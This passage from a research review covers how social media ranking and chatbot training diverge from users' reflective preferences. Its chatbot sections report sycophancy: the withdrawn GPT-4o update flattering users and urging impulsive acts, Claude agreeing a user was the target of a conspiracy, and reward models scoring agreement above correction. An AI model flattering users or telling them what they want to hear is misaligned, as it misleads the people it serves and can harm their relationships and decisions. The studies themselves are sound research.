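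The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). A preregistered replication gave −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans, so the mismatch for Democrats is the more dependable result. Participants in both parties thought the algorithm was closer to their values than it was.

Unlike Milli and colleagues, Epstein and colleagues also recorded some of what participants did, for 24 hours after collecting their feeds. The next table shows how closely participants' values matched those in the posts they engaged with.

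| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replies | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but many of their replies may have been arguments. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement but could still have strongly influenced the ranking. Epstein and colleagues cite a weight for a predicted reply of up to 27 times that of a predicted like, about half of what Jeff Allen's reading of the released code implies. Even at 27 times, if every like and repost counted as 1, replies would carry about two-thirds of the total weight. The algorithm would then show people more posts they argue with, and their replies would lead it to show still more.

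The evidence for this loop is thin. The behavioural data consist of 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. Only about 65 of these would be replies, so a few argumentative users could have produced the pattern. Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test with more data.

Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, a summary of the study, goes further and reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The table shows the opposite for likes and reposts, which made up more than nine in ten of the recorded actions. A platform that learned only from those two would probably have served its users' values better than one that weighted replies heavily. Much of the mismatch may therefore come from how X combined different kinds of engagement.

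X may have changed this since the 2024 measurements. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quoted a post in which Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that angry replies had been causing people to see more such content. He added that X had recently raised the weight of predicted replies to friends' posts fifteenfold, which he said cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude. Someone outside the company would have to repeat the measurements to confirm the reduction.

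People may want to see posts that conflict with their values. A nurse who puts caring first, for example, may want to read furious posts about hospital budgets. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) comes closer to asking people what they want in a feed. Its two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, tested controls that let users set the weight of each value, and a program re-ranked the feed accordingly. The new feeds fitted users' values and differed substantially from the engagement-based ones. Participants had more at stake than in an ordinary survey because their answers changed what they saw. However, Epstein told 404 Media that he worried about feeds in which everything agrees with the user's values, which is much the same problem that appeared in the Twitter simulation.

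### Ten coins for eight posts

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, compared the same people's behaviour and answers. They recruited Americans aged 18 to 24 who used social media for news and gave them one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts, reacting as they naturally would. Four posts were low quality: one from an untrustworthy outlet, one promoting a conspiracy theory, and two from highly partisan sources, one on each side. The other four came from a trustworthy outlet, a fact-checker and two science publications.

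Participants then saw eight new posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in their ideal feed. Kim and colleagues counted a gap when someone had engaged with a low-quality post but gave that kind of post one coin or none. Of the 38 people who passed the other checks, 34 showed a gap.

That proportion is high partly because the threshold is easy to meet. Ten coins spread evenly over eight posts come to 1.25 each, so one coin is close to an average share and hardly a rejection. Someone who gave two coins to each of the four high-quality posts would have two left for the other four, and would show a gap if she had engaged with almost any low-quality post during her minute of scrolling. The posts also differed between the two tasks, so she may have liked one particular partisan post without wanting partisan posts in general.

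Kim and colleagues mainly wanted to learn how people understood their gaps, so they excluded the four participants without one and analysed 20 who completed interviews. These 20 engaged with low-quality posts about as much as with high-quality ones but gave significantly more coins to the high-quality ones. Because they were selected for having a gap, we can infer little from this contrast about how common or large such gaps are among young adults.

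Participants mostly blamed the algorithms, which they thought put engagement ahead of the quality they themselves cared about. One said that liking a single conspiracy post had flooded the feed with similar ones. Another complained that the platform pushed popular material that "isn't necessarily what I want". Those most satisfied with their feeds felt in control of them. No algorithm adapted the mock feed to anyone's behaviour, yet participants still engaged with kinds of posts to which they later gave few coins. Their explanations therefore can't account for the gap in the experiment, though they may well be right about real feeds. Haste is a more likely cause, since participants had a minute to react to eight posts and were told to act on instinct. Curiosity could be another.

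In the interviews, participants also built an ideal feed from 15 posts for one of three fictional users: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. These feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement even less than random orderings did. Participants favoured more trustworthy sources, and their feeds mixed political views about as much as the engagement-based ranking did. That is more encouraging than the Twitter simulation, in which people's answers reduced their exposure to opponents. But participants were designing a feed for someone else and explaining their choices to an interviewer, so they may have shown more concern for balance than they would when picking posts for themselves.

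### Why the sizes differ

These gaps can't be ranked by size because the researchers compared different things. A correlation of −0.15 between values and promoted posts can't be converted into a share of unwanted tweets, and 34 out of 38 is the number of people who had a gap, however small.

Some of the variation, though, comes from the content. In the Twitter audit, the same people answered the same question about both timelines, and the result changed direction when Milli and colleagues looked at political tweets alone. An engagement-based feed may suit someone who follows sport and cookery accounts well, but serve someone who follows politics worse than no ranking. An average over all content would hide this difference. Kim and colleagues chose low-quality news because they had reason to expect a gap there, so their result doesn't show whether one exists for holiday photos or repair videos.

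The measured gap also depends on how the question is asked. A participant can say "yes" to every tweet she sees, and most participants wanted most of them. With a limited number of coins, she has to choose. A person who would happily answer "yes" to both a science post and a partisan one may still give the science post three coins and the partisan one none. If she had engaged with both in the mock feed, the coins would show a gap between engagement and stated preference that the yes-or-no question would miss. A platform can use yes-or-no answers to learn which posts are acceptable, but coins measure which ones people would choose when they can't have everything, which is closer to the problem of filling a feed.

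The answers may also have been less reflective than they appear. Milli and colleagues describe survey answers as more reflective than engagement, and answering several questions about a tweet probably does make people think a little harder. But participants rated each tweet while it was still in front of them, and they also answered questions about whether it had made them angry, which may have drawn attention to their anger. Kim and colleagues' participants allocated their coins in the same survey as the one-minute feed. The questionnaire about values on X covered longer-lasting commitments but not what people wanted to read.

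None of these researchers asked participants the next day whether they were glad to have seen the posts. The gap might have been wider by then if people had come to regard an evening of political quarrels as wasted, or narrower if they had learned something they needed to know from a tweet they didn't want at the time.

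## How far do chatbot ratings diverge from later judgments?

On 28 April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, three days after finishing its release. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In an earlier trial, a small number of users had seemed to like the update.

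### An update that passed its user trial

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The weight of each signal shapes the finished model. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers these clicks useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes that the update as a whole weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

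OpenAI's update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and described no experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it's unclear how much of the sycophancy those ratings caused.

The model generally did well on OpenAI's standard test questions before the release, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users in the trial had responded positively.

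That trial was poorly suited to catching the fault because OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, the same kind of feedback that had just helped to train the model. If people tend to approve of flattery, a flattering model scores higher in both training and the trial.

The withdrawal doesn't show that users changed their minds. OpenAI's staff watched two days of wider use, including users' feedback, and concluded the model wasn't behaving as they wanted. They didn't report whether the people who had liked it in the trial still liked it a week later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. That may be right, but the company published no long-term feedback to compare it with.

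### How training enlarges a small preference

If raters slightly prefer answers that agree with the user, training can produce a model that agrees most of the time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. They start from the usual form of RLHF, which penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour. If training finds the best possible trade-off between score and penalty, each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by $e^{kr}$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here $r$ is the answer's score from the reward model, and $k$ is the strength of the training, which is greater when the penalty is weaker.

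Suppose a user writes that antibiotics will cure her cold, and the model has only two possible answers: agree with her or correct her. If it agreed with probability $a$ before training, its new probability $a'$ satisfies

$$\frac{a'}{1-a'} = \frac{a}{1-a}\times e^{k(r_{\text{agree}}-r_{\text{correct}})}$$

If 60 raters in 100 prefer the answer that agrees, the Bradley–Terry model sets the gap between the scores at the logarithm of 60/40, or 0.41. Training therefore multiplies the odds of agreement by $1.5^k$. A model that agrees 30% of the time before training has odds of 0.43. With $k = 5$, training raises the odds to 0.43 × 7.6, or about 3.3, so the model agrees 76% of the time. The table gives the share of agreeing answers after training, starting from 30% in each case.

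| Raters who prefer agreement | $k = 1$ | $k = 5$ | $k = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 22% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 55% | 34% | 54% | 76% |
| 60% | 39% | 76% | 96% |

Training pushes the model towards whichever answer scores higher, rather than reproducing the raters' 60–40 split. Only the penalty stops the model from giving the higher-scoring answer every time.

Shapira and colleagues prove that training increases agreement on a prompt exactly when the average of $e^{kr}$ is higher for the model's agreeing answers than for its correcting ones. For light training, it's enough to compare their average scores. If the Bradley–Terry model accurately describes the raters, light training also increases agreement when the log odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, averaged over all such pairs, are positive.

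Training can reduce a model's agreement with users even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose agreement beats nine in ten of the model's corrections by 60 votes to 40 but loses to the tenth, an unusually tactful one, by 99 to 1. Raters prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds in its favor are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so training reduces agreement. In principle, a developer could therefore reduce sycophancy without changing raters' tastes, by getting the model to produce corrections that people like. Conversely, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can make heavy training increase agreement where light training would reduce it.

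Developers can also generate several answers and show the user the one that a reward model scores highest. If a model agrees with the user 30% of the time and generates five answers, at least one will agree 83% of the time. If answers can only agree or disagree, and agreement scores even slightly higher, the user will see an agreeing answer whenever there is one, so a 51% majority among raters has the same effect as a 90% majority.

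The same arithmetic shows how reweighting several signals could change a model abruptly, as OpenAI believes happened. Suppose the primary signal scores the correction 1 point higher, while the thumbs signal scores agreement 1.5 points higher. If the thumbs signal has 30% of the weight, the correction leads by 0.25 points overall, and with $k = 5$ the model from the example agrees 11% of the time. At 50%, agreement leads by 0.25 points and the model agrees 60% of the time. These numbers are invented because OpenAI hasn't published its weights.

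Shapira and colleagues tested their prediction on public reward models. They took factual questions and added either a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. Although correcting responses scored higher on most prompts, a model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic overall than it was before that training.

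They also suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, because she may share the misconception in it. If they are right, thumbs ratings in a chat product carry more risk than comparisons by contractors, because the ratings come from the person who asked the question.

One remedy is to subtract points from agreeing answers when the user's belief is false. In the two-answer example, subtracting 0.41 would keep agreement at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty just large enough to prevent an increase changes the trained model least. But the penalty requires a program that can reliably recognise agreement, and it doesn't reduce agreement below the original 30%.

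### Advice about a quarrel

Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and found that researchers use "sycophancy" both for agreeing with false statements, such as one about antibiotics, and for approving of a user's conduct, such as telling a man he was right to shout at his brother. They point out that Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model tested on a benchmark of whether models give in to factual challenges, but as the least sycophantic on a benchmark of responses to people seeking advice. The 30–40% figure for factual questions therefore can't be assumed to hold for personal advice.

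Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) introduced the advice benchmark in *ELEPHANT*. They presented 11 models with each side of the same conflicts and found that, in 48% of cases, the models told both parties they weren't in the wrong. They also report that the preference datasets developers use for training reward this kind of sycophancy.

In a separate set of three experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how such advice affects the people who receive it. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum whose users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that supported either the poster or the forum's judgment. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds of chat. The researchers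 randomly assigned participants to a model told to treat their actions as justified or to one told to treat them as unjustified.

The next table shows how much higher or lower participants' answers were, on seven-point scales, when the model took their side. The "tone" experiment also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the "source" experiment varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it.

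| | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, participants also trusted the agreeable model's competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one.

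The difference in quality ratings is modest. A rough calculation from the live chat's confidence interval suggests that a random person from the agreeable group would rate the reply higher than one from the other group about 59 times in 100, counting ties as half. That is close to the 60–40 split in the antibiotics example, although people there chose between two answers, while each participant here talked to only one version of the model.

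In Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint, participants rated the model and stated their willingness to make amends in the same survey, immediately after the chat. The researchers consider that willingness an important outcome, but it is not a later judgment of the advice. At the end of the study, the researchers told participants whether the model had been set to agree or disagree with them. They reported no new ratings from that point, when participants would have been better informed, or from a month later, when ratings might have reflected how the quarrel turned out.

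It also isn't clear that people who were less willing to apologise were worse off. In the imagined disputes, Reddit users had at least judged the poster to be in the wrong. For the live chat, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, and no one established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues also left out a neutral adviser, because people often interpreted neutral replies as approval. One model approved of what the participant had done and the other disapproved, so the lower willingness to make amends could come from the approval, the disapproval or both. People who prefer approval to criticism might still prefer balanced advice to either.

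In the "source" experiment, participants rated a reply more highly when they thought a person had written it, but it affected their judgment of the dispute no more than when they thought an AI had written it. Ratings are therefore also a poor guide to how much advice has influenced someone.

### A puzzle with a right answer

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, used a puzzle with a definite answer, unlike the debatable question of whether someone should apologise. They asked 557 people to find a hidden rule about sets of three numbers with an AI's help. They adapted the puzzle from a classic task by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which someone who sees 2, 4, 6 may guess that the rule is "even numbers going up by two", when any rising sequence will do. If an assistant offers 8, 10, 12 as another example, they become more confident without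 learning whether 1, 2, 3 would also fit.

In Batista and Griffiths's experiment, where people tried to discover a rule, an unmodified chatbot suppressed discovery and inflated confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic. People who saw examples drawn without bias from the true rule discovered it about five times as often. The experiment measured accuracy and confidence, but did not ask people to judge the help later. Accuracy is a reasonable substitute for that later judgment, because people trying to find a rule would presumably be disappointed to learn they had got it wrong. If they had been asked before they knew the answer, their ratings of how useful the chat was would probably have missed the problem.

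### Approval and regret in Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, come closer to measuring later judgments because they looked for expressions of regret in real conversations. The study, led by the AI company Anthropic, used language models to analyse 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. The models flagged conversations that might lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't their own, or act against their values. Sharma and colleagues call this disempowerment potential. In some of these conversations, Claude agreed that the user was the target of a conspiracy, declared a partner "toxic", or wrote romantic messages for the user to send word for word.

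Severe cases of each kind made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe potential was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (less than 1%).

Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations on which users had submitted feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Topic could account for part of the difference if people generally give more thumbs-up to personal conversations than to coding sessions. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may have a lasting wish to defer to the AI, and so might approve of these conversations on reflection too.

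The researchers found signs in 0.018% of the December conversations, or about one in 5,600, that a user had acted against their own values on the AI's advice. Typically, someone had sent a message that Claude had drafted, then returned to say "I regretted it instantly" or "it wasn't me". The same people who had asked for the advice were now judging it in hindsight. The true rate is probably higher, because the researchers could count only people who returned to the same conversation and expressed regret. They didn't count people who returned to say how well a message had gone, so the share of users who came to regret the advice can't be calculated from these data.

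Regret is also an unreliable sign of harm. In another 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and often acted on them, for example by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. Most still held the beliefs and expressed no regret.

Anthropic's own summary of the study reports that approval fell below the baseline when a conversation showed signs that the user had acted against her values, but stayed above it when she had adopted false beliefs and acted on them. A thumbs-down can therefore work as hindsight feedback, but only if the user returns after things have gone wrong and realises that they have.

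Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model, also called a preference model, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On artificial prompts, it sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with more disempowerment potential. Instructing raters and developers to favour those qualities evidently didn't remove the problem, although the test doesn't show how much this model affected Claude.

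### What developers say they aim for

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it was revising how it collected and used feedback in order to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In "What we're optimizing ChatGPT for" (August 2025), it said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came to do. It also said it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, not just whether people had liked an answer in the moment.

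In the same statement, OpenAI said it paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly. Retention covers a longer period than a thumbs-up, but it may reward the same behaviour. Participants in experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues said they were more likely to return to the model that took their side, although no one checked whether they did.

Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document on how the company wants the model to behave, reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. This standard leaves room for users who may have good reasons to defer to Claude. Someone who asks for a piece of code, for instance, may not want to learn how to write it.

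These statements describe aims, whereas OpenAI has documented that it used thumbs data as a training signal in the April 2025 update. It hasn't explained how it measures long-term satisfaction or how much weight that has in training. In their statements, neither company mentions asking users for a later judgment and training on the answer.

A written aim can still influence training. Sharma and colleagues note that developers now often train models partly on artificial examples generated from documents such as a constitution. But these examples rely on a model's prediction of what people would endorse on reflection, which may be wrong. A model may also fail to follow a written rule. OpenAI's Model Spec, its equivalent of a constitution, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the April update.

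## How do platforms turn survey answers into ranking signals?

Companies that run feeds have explained in more detail than chatbot developers how they ask users what they think on reflection and use the answers in ranking. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, is based on a one-day workshop where 18 people from seven large platforms, three universities and an institute shared what they had learned. Five of the seven platforms were already using item-level surveys.

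Platforms all use much the same method. They choose a question, show it to a random sample of viewers, correct for who answers, train a model to predict everyone else's answers, and add its predictions to the value function.

### From a question to a ranking score

The wording of a survey strongly affects the answers. Workshop participants often got different results when they asked whether a post made the reader angry than when they asked whether it would make people angry. They also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, so a passable video could score almost as high as an excellent one. In 2018, YouTube tried a scale on which four of the five options were favourable, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding", so that people who liked a video had to say how much.

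Platforms may also pick a question because of what its answers correlate with. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can try wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial demotion. The ranking then appears to follow users' wishes, although staff had already decided what to demote.

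Next, the platform shows the question after a random sample of views. Likes come from people who choose to click Like, and a small share of users often produces most of them. Showing the question at random gives viewers who rarely click Like the same chance to express an opinion.

Most people ignore the question, though. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) cites an average response rate of 0.75% for online surveys. Those who answer may also differ from those who don't. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) studied a customer-service chat and found that customers who left no rating probably had worse experiences than those who left one.

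Platforms usually correct for uneven response rates with inverse propensity weighting. They estimate how likely each viewer was to answer and weight each answer by one divided by that probability. If frequent viewers answer 10% of surveys and occasional viewers 2%, the weights are 10 and 50. An occasional viewer's answer counts five times as much because it represents five times as many people who saw the question.

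Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe how TikTok turns survey answers into ranking signals. One model predicts whether a viewer will submit an answer, based largely on how many surveys she has submitted before. TikTok uses these predictions to weight the answers that train a second model, which predicts what viewers will say. The researchers tested how often the second model gave a higher "dislike" score to a video that someone had disliked than to one that someone hadn't. Weighting raised this figure from 74% to 77% for all respondents, and from 71% to 86% for the quarter least likely to answer.

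That is encouraging, but TikTok could run the test only on people who answered. The weights are valid only if those people resemble non-respondents with the same measured characteristics. If the few occasional viewers who reply are the satisfied ones, multiplying their answers by five amplifies the bias. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may tap an answer at random, which weighting for response rates can't fix.

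Google researchers Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues (2020) found in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* that the same correction improved predictions for groups with low response rates without harming predictions for other groups. User satisfaction rose when they used the corrected predictions for ranking in live experiments.

The platform has survey answers for almost none of the viewer-video pairs it needs to rank, so it has to predict the rest. One platform at the workshop reported that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with actual answers, which is weak for any single choice. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, the viewer would agree with the model's ranking of two videos only about 56 times in 100.

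Weak predictions can still improve a whole feed. With the same correlation, showing only the tenth of videos with the highest predicted answers would raise the average answer by about 0.35 standard deviations. But several platforms found that the same model could work well for one kind of content and badly for another, such as cats and politics, so the benefit may be uneven.

Finally, the platform gives the prediction its own weight and adds it to the value function, alongside predicted likes and follows. For the satisfaction survey, TikTok predicts the answer "I don't like it", so that prediction needs a negative weight to push disliked videos down.

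### An invented example

Suppose an app asks viewers whether a video was worth their time. It asks 1,000 frequent and 1,000 occasional viewers about a prank video, and the same numbers about a bicycle-repair lesson. Frequent viewers answer 10% of the time and occasional viewers 2%, so the app counts each occasional viewer's answer five times as much as a frequent viewer's. To keep the example simple, assume the app uses the overall weighted share of "yes" answers for each video as its prediction for everyone. It adds half of that share to the video's predicted engagement score.

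| | Prank | Repair lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Score for predicted engagement | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| "Yes" from frequent viewers | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| "Yes" from occasional viewers | 6 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Share of "yes", unweighted | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Share of "yes", weighted | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Final score with unweighted answers | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Final score with weighted answers | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The weighted share for the prank is (70 + 5 × 6) / (100 + 5 × 20) = 0.50. The prank ranks first on engagement alone and stays first when the app adds the unweighted answers, but the repair lesson overtakes it when the app uses the weighted answers.

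This result depends on the multiplier the app's staff chose. If they had multiplied the survey share by 0.3 instead of 0.5, the prank would have won by 0.75 to 0.74. The result also depends on very few people. If four more of the 20 occasional viewers had said "yes" to the prank, the two videos would have tied, and the app has no data on what the other 980 thought.

### From YouTube to Facebook Reels

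YouTube was using predicted survey answers by 2019. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Kumthekar and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that predicted several outcomes at once for each candidate video. *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video* (Elfrink, 2019) divides them into engagement, such as clicks and time spent, and satisfaction, such as likes and dismissals. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the satisfaction outcomes also included survey answers.

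Zhao and colleagues let the different prediction tasks share parts of one neural network. Sharing can help with survey answers because the network learns about videos and viewers from abundant data such as clicks, so it needs fewer answers to learn how satisfaction relates to them. YouTube later said it had trained a model to predict potential survey responses "for everyone". This system still combines several tasks, and *Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models* (2026) reports that engineers added predictions of likes, dislikes, subscriptions and continued viewing to improve its training.

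In January 2026, Meta described a survey system for Reels, Facebook's short-video feed. Each day, Meta randomly selects a share of viewing sessions and asks viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta weights the answers to correct for non-response, reduces them to two classes and trains the User True Interest Survey model to predict the class. It feeds the prediction into the value function, which modestly boosts videos that seem to match the viewer's interests and lowers the rank of those that don't.

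Meta compared this model with its earlier rule for inferring people's interests. Precision, the share of flagged videos that viewers confirmed as matches, rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. Recall, the share of true matches that the system flagged, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. Accuracy, the share of all videos it classified correctly, rose from 59.5% to 71.5%.

Taken together, these figures imply that about 39% of the videos were true matches. The approximate results for every 1,000 videos would therefore be:

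| | Earlier rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| True matches, flagged | 178 | 260 |
| True matches, missed | 215 | 133 |
| Poor matches, wrongly flagged | 191 | 151 |
| Poor matches, correctly left alone | 416 | 456 |

Labeling every video a poor match would have been correct about 61% of the time, slightly more often than Meta's earlier rule, so much of the improvement reflects how badly Meta inferred interests before. The survey model is clearly better, but it still missed a third of true matches, and more than a third of the videos it flagged as good matches were poor ones.

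In live tests with more than 10 million users, the model raised the number of high survey ratings by 5.4% and cut low ones by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta also reported better retention but gave no figure.

Meta's model design limits how much the survey answers can add. Meta trained the survey model as a thin layer on top of its main ranking model, using that model's predictions of behaviour and some new features of users and videos as inputs. This lets Meta extend a few thousand answers a day to a very large feed. But if two videos have the same predicted engagement and similar features, the survey model can't separate them, even if viewers would later judge them very differently.

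### Which question predicts that people come back?

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared Meta's question about interests with two others. One was "Was this video worth your time?" The other, which they call Retentive Relevance, was how likely viewers were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they surveyed people in 18 countries on a large social media platform right after a video, even if they had skipped it.

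People who gave a kind of content high scores on one question tended to do so on the others. The new question had a correlation of 0.63 with "worth your time" and 0.58 with the interests question. It was closer to "worth your time" for practical or emotional content, such as DIY and motivational videos, and closer to the interests question for celebrities, technology and fashion.

The researchers then tried to predict whether each respondent would return to watch videos the next day. Their baseline model used 28 days of past behaviour, that day's activity, details of the video and basic facts about the user. They added survey answers to this model one question at a time.

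| Survey answer added | Answers collected | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Likely to return for more like this | 63,708 | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Worth your time | 76,263 | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Matches your interests | 58,872 | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the new question improved accuracy significantly. It was likely to do best because it asked people to predict what the researchers then measured. A person who opens the app every night can truthfully say that she is very likely to return, but the baseline already included her recent habits, so her answer must have added information that wasn't in the logs.

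Bakhshi and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer their question to "worth your time". But people may return to things they consider a waste of time. At ten o'clock, the woman in the earlier example could accurately have said both that a clip was "barely" worth her time and that she was "very likely" to return for more. If a platform chooses its survey question by how well the answers predict return, it will choose the one that moves this clip up her feed. Another possible explanation is that "worth your time" doesn't distinguish well between videos. Workshop participants called it a low bar that most content clears.

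To use the new question in ranking, the researchers trained a simple model to predict whether a viewer would answer "likely" or "very likely" rather than "unlikely" or "very unlikely". They left out neutral answers because these made the predictions worse. If $p$ is the predicted probability of a favourable answer and $B$ is the score the video had before, the new score is

$$V = \begin{cases} B + \alpha & \text{if } p > 0.76 \\ B & \text{if } 0.38 \le p \le 0.76 \\ B - \beta\,(0.38 - p) & \text{if } p < 0.38 \end{cases}$$

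Staff set the size of the boost, $\alpha$, and the strength of the demotion, $\beta$. They chose the upper threshold so that viewers' own answers would justify about 80% of boosts. For demotions, they aimed for only 60%, so about 40% of demoted videos would be ones the viewer wanted more of. Demotion is weak near the threshold and grows stronger as the prediction gets worse, which limits the damage from borderline errors.

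In a 14-day experiment, this change increased sessions per user by 0.030%, or three extra sessions per 10,000, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004% to 0.056%. Complaints fell by much more, with reported content down 1.36%, other negative feedback down 1.53% and taps on "not interested" down 2.6%. These results may be more meaningful for users, since people rarely report a video they are glad to have seen. Bakhshi and colleagues caution that such a short experiment and a model of next-day return can't establish longer-run value to users.

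### Training the ranking model on answers directly

All these systems predict survey answers and then add the prediction to a formula. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes EASQ, a system at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou that instead uses the answers to train the ranking model itself.

Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" at the bottom of the screen while the video is still playing. Viewers can tap "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". The question appears only after they have watched seven seconds or half of the video, so the sample leaves out videos that people rejected immediately. Kuaishou shows it on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those viewers tap an answer, which yields less than one answer per 10,000 views.

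There are so few survey answers that behavioural data would outweigh them in ordinary training. Li and colleagues therefore give the model two branches. The main branch learns from behaviour, and the second learns from the questionnaire, using a small set of additional parameters. The main branch can use those parameters, but its training can't overwrite them. Errors on the questionnaire task don't alter the main model's parameters either. This keeps a handful of answers from destabilising the feed.

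A third part of the training pushes the main branch towards the questionnaire results. It adapts direct preference optimisation, a way of training chatbots on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Take one video that satisfied a viewer and one that didn't. Let $m$ be the main branch's preference for the satisfying video, measured as the difference between the logarithms of the two videos' scores, and let $q$ be the same difference in the questionnaire branch. The penalty is

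$$L = -\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.1(m-q)}}$$

This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry penalty for a reward model. If the two branches prefer the satisfying video equally strongly, the penalty is 0.69. It falls to 0.47 if the main branch's preference is stronger by 5, and rises if that preference is weaker. Chatbot developers normally compare against a frozen copy of the model, but Kuaishou compares against the questionnaire branch and keeps updating it so that new answers can affect the ranking quickly.

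When someone opens the app, only the main branch ranks the videos, and the formula no longer needs a separate survey term. Staff still set how strongly survey answers count relative to behaviour during training.

On past questionnaire data, EASQ ranked videos about 3% better than the strongest rival method, and some of the rivals also used survey answers. In the live test, Li and colleagues compared EASQ only with Kuaishou's existing model, so we don't know whether training on answers directly would beat a well-made survey term in real use.

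### What counts as success

The companies judged these systems on several outcomes. The TikTok row below compares a refined version of its survey model with a simpler one, so it doesn't measure the effect of using surveys versus not using them. Kuaishou has pairs of figures because it ran its test in two parts of its service.

| | Test | Users coming back | Engagement | Survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
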